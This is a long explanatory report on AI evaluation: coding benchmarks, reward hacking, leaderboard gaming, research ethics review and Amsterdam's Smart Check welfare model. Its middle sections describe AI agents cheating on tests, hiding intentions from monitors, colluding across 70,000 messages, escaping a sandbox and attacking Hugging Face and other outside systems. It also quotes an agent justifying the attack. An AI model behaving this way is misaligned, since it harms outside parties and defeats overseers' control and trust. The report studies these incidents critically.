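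Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. The researchers therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so that a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the tests, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

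Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

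Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a maintainer would merge the code. Hidden tests check each change, and a maintainer's written criteria also cover code style and project conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blocking*, meaning a change that fails one scores zero however good the rest of it is. Others test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code. The table gives some of the scores at launch.

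| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The models' scores differ much more on the new version than on the old one. A score of 45.5 per cent is a weighted total of the criteria each change meets, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge that share of the changes. The standard is also higher than the one the projects applied. In 80 per cent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, often because reviewers found subtle mistakes in the original. Some of the human programmers might have scored badly too.

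These criteria are a better proxy than tests alone because they include things that tests leave out, but they are still a proxy. If a company trained a model on similar criteria, the model might learn to avoid the specific things maintainers have complained about, which is not quite the same as writing code they would want to keep.

### When cheating spreads

Cheating on a coding test does little harm by itself if someone notices, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat can change how a model behaves elsewhere. They studied models that learned to cheat during production reinforcement learning, the kind a company uses to train its products. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting the systems monitoring the model, and sabotaging safety research.

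Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A company that checked its model only by chatting to it could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Changing how the task was described worked better. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model may write the same code as before, but it is now following its instructions instead of breaking them. Rewarding the cheat therefore no longer rewards disobedience, which might otherwise carry over to other situations. That explanation is plausible, but Rogero notes that researchers don't really understand why the method works.

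Models still cheat under inoculation prompting, so developers can keep seeing which tests are easy to cheat on and repair them. Later work has found gaps in the method, and the Anthropic researchers recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

The more obvious remedy is to have another model watch for cheating and penalise it during training. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. In experiments by OpenAI, models trained this way learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning while continuing to cheat. Repairing the faulty test whenever the monitor finds a cheat avoids this problem, though it takes more work.

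How readily cheating spreads seems to vary between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, the cheating spread to other coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. This is a narrower spread than from cheating to sabotage, but it suggests the Anthropic result may not hold equally for every model. Faisal reports that Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

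### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to cheat the benchmark's scoring.

Warning signs had appeared during training. Rogero, drawing on a conference talk about the incident, writes that OpenAI's models had exploited an internal system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

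The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that when companies relentlessly optimise models for user approval, task completion and benchmark scores, the resulting models cheat to get them. In its written reasoning, one agent in the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of the task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu presents the wider theory as a suspicion and admits that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

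Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. According to the company's September 2026 assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic called this recklessness, meaning that the models were willing to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

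Acemoglu reads this assessment as support for the theory about metrics. The assessment describes the behaviour the theory predicts, but it doesn't establish that narrow rewards caused that behaviour. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they ignored the signs that the systems were real.

Outsiders have had limited ways to check what developers conclude about their own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal report to review the company's broader assessment of misalignment. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

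In the OpenAI case, the agents discussed how to fool the scoring program, which is strong evidence that they were after a high score. The evidence that training on such scores made them willing to attack outsiders is less direct. MacDiarmid's study shows that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3, as training progressed, increasingly favoured the grading program when it conflicted with human instructions. Neither study examined the models behind the break-ins.

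The tendency behind the July attack doesn't seem to depend on the particular faults in OpenAI's set-up, although poor isolation made the attack possible and the agents' messages may have encouraged them to copy one another. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its tests in which every target was simulated. GPT-6 Astra's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and it attacked unauthorised targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what it could do in ordinary use.

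It is therefore plausible that narrow rewards contributed to the break-ins, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Newer models differ from older ones in both skill and training, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. A developer could get closer to an answer by training the same model twice, once on tests it can cheat and once with the loopholes closed, and counting how often each version attacks systems outside its task.

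## Benchmark scores in place of progress, and what funding leaves unasked

Developers also use coding tests to compare models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers and companies treat higher scores as progress in AI. This practice took hold in the 1980s, when an American government agency needed a way to decide whom to fund.

### How scores came to decide funding

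*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this history through interviews, archives and data on 90,000 papers. From the 1960s, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, gave a few leading AI groups large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers often couldn't judge the work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they watched how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted.

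AI researchers made big promises based on results from toy problems. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. By the late 1980s, commercial AI systems had also disappointed their buyers, and much of the field's funding was gone.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had never heard, and whoever got the most words right would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. The approach became known as the *common task framework*, or the shared-task method. One researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but there was little other money.

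Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed hand-written rules, while one from the company BBN used statistics learned from data. The statistical program narrowly won, though linguists had dismissed its approach as "dumb engineering". Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based system easily. Counting correct words, though a crude measure, settled a dispute that had lasted for years.

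The method spread to other areas, such as computer vision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a modern benchmark: something to predict, data split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Koch and Peterson write that a record score eventually became almost a requirement for publishing at the leading machine learning conferences.

### How benchmarks narrowed the field

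In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but it had about 6,000 times as many adjustable numbers. Koch and Peterson found that publications on neural networks began to increase rapidly the next year. Research on other methods stayed at roughly its old level while the field as a whole grew quickly.

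They attribute this partly to benchmarks. If a paper counts as important only when it beats the record, the safest project is a small improvement on the method that holds it. After 2012, the most reliable improvement was a larger network trained on more data. Researchers had once published graphs of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these graphs. Methods that were cheaper to run or easier to explain received less attention.

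Faster chips, larger datasets and corporate money also favoured neural networks, and Koch and Peterson don't separate the effects of these from the effect of benchmarks. Neural networks may also have been the best approach. To find out, someone would have to give the neglected methods comparable resources, and nobody has. Koch and Peterson credit the narrow focus with the field's fastest progress, but think it's impossible to answer whether such a field is better or worse at building knowledge than one that explores more freely.

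Benchmarks also helped when neural networks were unpopular. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma against them and suspects that acceptance would have taken many more years without a striking result on a test everyone understood. This is the best defence of benchmarks as a check on hype, because an unknown team can beat a famous one on new data, whereas a grant manager swayed by confident presentations will probably favour whoever is already famous.

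Machine learning benchmarks have worked even though, in theory, they should have failed quickly. Statisticians recommended locking test data away, but machine learning researchers put it online and competed over it for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, therefore calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Their record is a good reason to keep using them, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular score still tracks ability.

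### Publishing the best of several scores

Taking a test several times can raise a score without improving the model. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, lets anyone type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with the same kind of formula that reward models use, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these comparisons and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The study found no private models from academic laboratories.

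Suppose a company has several versions of a model whose true ratings are all 1,200, but chance in the voting gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The second column of the table shows the average measured rating of the best-scoring version. The last two columns assume that the versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Versions tested | Best rating if all are equally good | Best rating if quality varies | True quality of that version |
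|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,208 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 1,222 | 1,211 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 1,228 | 1,214 |

With 27 equally good versions, the company gains 20 points from luck alone. If the versions vary in quality, half of the 28-point gain is real and half is luck. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Collecting fresh votes for the chosen version would remove the luck, but it wouldn't show whether the answers voters prefer are good.

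Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Their estimate of the gain from submitting many versions is less reliable, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

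Companies with more models on the Arena also collect more of its prompts and votes, which they can train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. In one experiment, making Arena data 70 per cent of a model's training mix raised its win rate on a test with similar prompts from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

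The paper discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the Arena. The researchers recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of private versions at perhaps three per company. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a high rating took.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind METR's study of maintainers, had two problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software engineers checked 1,699 tasks from open-source projects and kept 500 that seemed fair. It became a standard test for new models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

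OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests required extra work, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

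The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had picked because they were hard. That is 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84 per cent, not far above the record at the time.

The other problem was that models had seen some of the answers. The tasks and their official fixes are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies to test what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't specify.

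Faulty tests lower a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, while remembered answers raise it. OpenAI didn't measure how much of any model's score came from memory, so nobody can simply correct the published figures. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and less serious leaks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

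Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder, so the gap can't be read as a measure of cheating or memory.

### Scores that may measure something else

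A benchmark with secret answers and flawless marking can still test the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored the answers.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
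| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Where researchers did define what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on tasks that happened to be available, which can introduce hidden limits. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

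The lack of statistics matters most when scores are close. Suppose two models each have an 80 per cent chance of solving any of 500 problems, and their successes are independent. Their scores will differ by two percentage points or more around four times in ten. A two-point lead that a company announces may therefore be due to chance. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas over leaderboard gains, adds that changing the random numbers used in training can alter scores by much more than a reported improvement.

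The newest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often didn't. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability.

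The clearest case is BBQ, a test whose accuracy score is supposed to measure social bias. Its rankings of models matched those of reasoning tests better than those of other bias tests, so a good score may mainly show that a model reasons well. BBQ is also often the only bias test that companies report when they release a commercial model.

Desai and colleagues caution that two tests of bias may disagree because one is bad, or because their designers had different but reasonable ideas of bias. High agreement between tests of knowledge and reasoning is also ambiguous, since models that know more may actually reason better. In either case, a single number labelled "bias" or "reasoning" needs more explanation than it usually gets.

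### Using scores for oversight

These weaknesses matter more when someone relies on a score to decide whether a system is safe. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI oversight depends largely on benchmarks and similar tests, which are subject to the same commercial pressures as the systems they assess. Teachers have to change their lessons to teach to a test, but the article argues that an AI benchmark can feed directly into the reward, so the model adapts without anyone having to work out how.

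That is true only of tests that developers use in training, and a regulator could keep its test secret. But developers can still adapt to a test they don't train on by using its scores to choose which model to release, as Meta's 27 versions show.

Inflated scores are the main worry when benchmarks are used in advertising, but scores that are too low are more dangerous when benchmarks are used for oversight. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that the company used software tasks to assess how well a model could act autonomously, one of the risks it tracked. In such an assessment, tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

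The article recommends oversight through "learning and inquiry" instead of fixed measurements. METR's study of maintainers is a small example of what inquiry can add, since further analysis of the test scores could not have shown which changes the maintainers would reject.

### The question no entry can answer

Keeping test answers secret, sampling better and using proper statistics would all make benchmarks better measures of ability, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether a system with that ability should exist.

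A benchmark might test how well programs identify demonstrators whose faces are partly covered. If one team's program identifies 80 per cent of them and another's identifies 85 per cent, the second team leads. A researcher who thinks the police shouldn't have such a tool has nothing to submit, so the leaderboard doesn't record the objection. The organisers could add scores for energy use or for equal accuracy across skin colours. This would change which program wins, but every entry would still be a program for identifying demonstrators.

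The organisers could allow "build nothing" as an entry and subtract points for harm, but they would first have to decide whose harm counts and how much, which is what people disagree about. In practice, whoever chooses the task has already judged it worth doing. DARPA chose tasks with military or commercial uses. Koch and Peterson cite their own earlier finding that industry and elite universities now produce most of the benchmarks in wide use.

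Researchers could still raise the question in their papers. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined whether they do in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, a study of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and recorded every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They began with a list of ethical principles and added other values as they found them, annotating more than 3,500 sentences.

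Performance appeared as a value in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation to new data in 89 per cent, building on past work in 88 per cent and efficiency in 84 per cent. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the researchers had looked specifically for such principles.

They also examined how each paper justified its project. Sixty-eight per cent of the papers did not mention a social need. Another 17 per cent named one without explaining its connection to the project, 11 per cent explained the connection to some extent, and 4 per cent did so rigorously. Two papers mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one discussed it.

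Two in a hundred is very few, even with some allowances. A paper about a faster training method may have no particular social need to discuss, and its authors may have thought about harm without using their limited space to write about it. Birhane and colleagues also deliberately chose famous papers, so their figures don't describe the average one, though other researchers do imitate famous papers. Birhane and colleagues further argue that the field defines values such as efficiency in ways that concentrate power, a claim that depends much more on their interpretation than the counts do.

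The closest study to a newer replication is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), which used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision and similar fields again emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. Across AI-related fields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade.

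Jiang and colleagues don't report how many papers named a social need or a possible harm, so the most striking figures from the earlier study have not been replicated. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic methods and found that they missed values expressed subtly. Both studies cover papers published before 2023, and practice may have changed since.

### Asking before paying or publishing

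University ethics boards mainly review research for risks to its participants. Much AI research has no participants, so it never reaches a board. In 2020, researchers at Stanford created an Ethics and Society Review to cover risks to everyone else. *ESR* (2021) explains that they attached it to grants because funding is a rare point at which a university has leverage over researchers.

Applicants write a short statement about who might suffer from their project and how they will reduce the risk. The funder first judges the proposals on merit and then sends an ethics panel only those it wants to support, according to CASBS, a social science research centre at Stanford. Faculty from several disciplines sit on the panel, comment on the statement and ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the money until the process is complete. In rare cases the panel may recommend against funding the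 project.

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, described the results in a letter to the National Science Foundation. The panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. It raised concerns about bias in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent.

One team proposed software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the software to design poisons. They planned to publish guidance on proper use, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for more help. The panel's organisers then developed a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

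This is good evidence that a review can reveal a danger the researchers had overlooked. The percentages are weaker evidence because they show how often the panel raised a concern, not how often a project changed or whether anyone avoided harm as a result. If four projects in five receive the same warning about bias, the warning also does little to distinguish the worrying projects from the rest. People who work with the review or the institute wrote the letter, which recommended the approach to another funder.

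NeurIPS asks about harm much later, when researchers submit a finished paper. In 2020 it began requiring a statement on broader impacts, and it now uses a checklist. According to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), the conference rejects papers without the checklist before review. One item covers whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and researchers may answer yes, no or "not applicable", with a justification of one or two sentences.

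The current guidelines, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), state that many papers are expected to be foundational research with no particular application. Researchers need to point out harmful uses only where there is a direct path to them. This is reasonable for a theorem, but it also makes the question of harm easy to avoid. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "not applicable", on the grounds that its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. That may well be right, but a researcher who hadn't thought about harm could satisfy the checklist with a similar sentence. The checklist is also completed only after the work is finished.

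### The case against such reviews

Reviews take time, and few people can do them well. Stanford HAI acknowledges this and suggests that a large funder add one or two reviewers to its existing panels instead of setting up separate ones. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal to a student whose salary depends on the grant, though it matters little to a three-year project.

Another objection is that nobody can predict what research will lead to. AlexNet's 1989 ancestor read handwritten digits, and a panel at the time would hardly have foreseen today's image generators. Birhane and colleagues list related complaints, including that social effects lie outside machine learning researchers' expertise and that impact statements are a "bureaucratic constraint". Poor foresight is a strong argument against letting a panel block basic research over distant harms, but a much weaker argument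 against blocking a project such as the toxicity software, where the dangerous use was close to the intended one.

Reviews may also restrict researchers' freedom. Koch and Peterson describe a long-standing belief that scientists need to choose their own questions because useful discoveries are unpredictable. A cautious panel could steer researchers towards uncontroversial projects, much as leaderboards steer them towards small improvements. But researchers who depend on grants were never entirely free. DARPA, for example, chose to fund speech recognition in the 1980s. Funders already choose what to support, and asking about harm adds a consideration to that choice.

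Requiring researchers to think about harm before they receive funding seems worthwhile on present evidence, since a plan is easier to change than a finished system. The case for giving panels a broad veto is weaker, because nobody has shown that panels can tell which projects will do harm.

Even Stanford's review panel only partly considers whether a project should go ahead. By the time the panel sees a proposal, the funder already wants to support it, and most of the discussion is about making it safer. In 26 per cent of projects, the panel, itself made up of professors, raised the concern that researchers had left affected communities out of the design, development or use of the system.

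## Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam: a dispute over the goal itself

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted representatives of the people the model would affect, and they asked the city to abandon it. The city removed some variables that critics considered discriminatory, tested the model for bias and tried it on real applicants in 2023, then stopped the project later that year.

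The news organisations Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model, along with data on its results. Their joint article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is on the Pulitzer Center's website.

The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch.

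### What the model learned to predict

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the person's home unannounced, and the payment may be delayed while they investigate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

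The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It was supposed to flag fewer applications and find serious errors in a larger share of those it flagged. Officials projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The label came from 3,400 past investigations, which staff had classified as "investigation worthy" or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city admitted this classification was open to subjective interpretation. The cases also weren't typical, since more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

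The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature contributed to a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

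Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on how someone counts its mistakes. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
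| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the last one because flags against them were more often mistaken.

The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, but it wouldn't give honest applicants the same risk, because

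wrongly flagged share = risk for an honest applicant × share of honest applicants

The figures in the table imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants in the data and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the city had brought the number of wrongly flagged applicants to 15 per cent of each group, the model would still have flagged 28 per cent of honest Dutch applicants and 37 per cent of honest non-Dutch ones. The 53 and 40 per cent figures depend on officials' judgements about which applications deserved investigation, so they may partly reflect bias.

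To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

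The city then *reweighted* the training data. A case with a weight of two affects training as much as two cases with a weight of one. Among cases worth investigating, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the statistical link between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating, including any indirect link through other features.

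In tests, reweighting removed much of the gap between nationalities, and the model seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in how often flags were mistaken grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants on average could hide discrimination against migrant women. Testing each combination of characteristics would leave fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

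### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged by caseworkers.

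Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which is plausible because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than the city normally sees. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though part of it could be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 people from equal numbers of men and women, a gap of this size would mean 55 women and 45 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

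The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method, false positives fell and the bias test was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. The journalists used figures the city had calculated for them, but the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications.

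Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, would have liked about 12 more months of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. City council members supported the alderman's decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

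### The benefit recipients' objection

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it called for the project to end.

The council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of possible fraud, and the developers removed age and some other variables in response. But its main objection would have applied even to a model that treated every group equally. The council wrote that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so it was "disproportionate" to process everyone's personal data in this way. At that rate, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applications would be fraudulent.

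The council also complained about a lack of democratic control. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch, after the city had worked on the model for years.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said its members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" They thought the city should deal with other problems, such as benefits that didn't keep up with the cost of living and the need to document every change that might affect eligibility. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a model could use similar methods but a different label.

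In *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, officials answered that better selection would spare honest applicants from investigation, prevent others from receiving money they would later have to repay, and help keep welfare affordable. The model only gave advice. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

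This is a reasonable reply to the charge of disproportion, since the city already screened every application and the model might have reduced the number of investigations. However, the pilot increased that number, which undermined the reply. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council had made an argument about proportionality, and its members' strong feelings did not make that argument wrong.

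The city also wasn't free to drop the goal completely. After the investigation appeared, a spokesperson said that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers select applications, although its own tests had found that the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times. Van der Vliet wasn't surprised by the bias, since the Participation Council had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

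In February 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A later advisory council has up to twelve seats, at least six of them for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025).

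### Against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a general argument against *predictive optimisation*, which it defines as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and make decisions about them on that basis. An example is a university admitting applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. The definition excludes a model that imitates past admissions officers, because such a model copies human judgements instead of predicting an outcome.

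Such systems appeal because they promise accurate, fair and efficient decisions with little human discretion. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *AI cannot predict the future*, a summary for general readers, that the systems are also cheap because they rely on existing data. The researchers found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including the American algorithm that used health-care cost in place of need. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

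Smart Check was not one of the eight cases, so it is a useful new test of Wang and colleagues' critique. It fits their definition only loosely, because an application is already correct or incorrect when the model scores it, and the label came from officials' judgements. Wang and colleagues accept that the boundaries can blur and say their critique applies more strongly the more closely a system matches the definition.

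| Flaw | Does it apply to Smart Check? |
|---|---|
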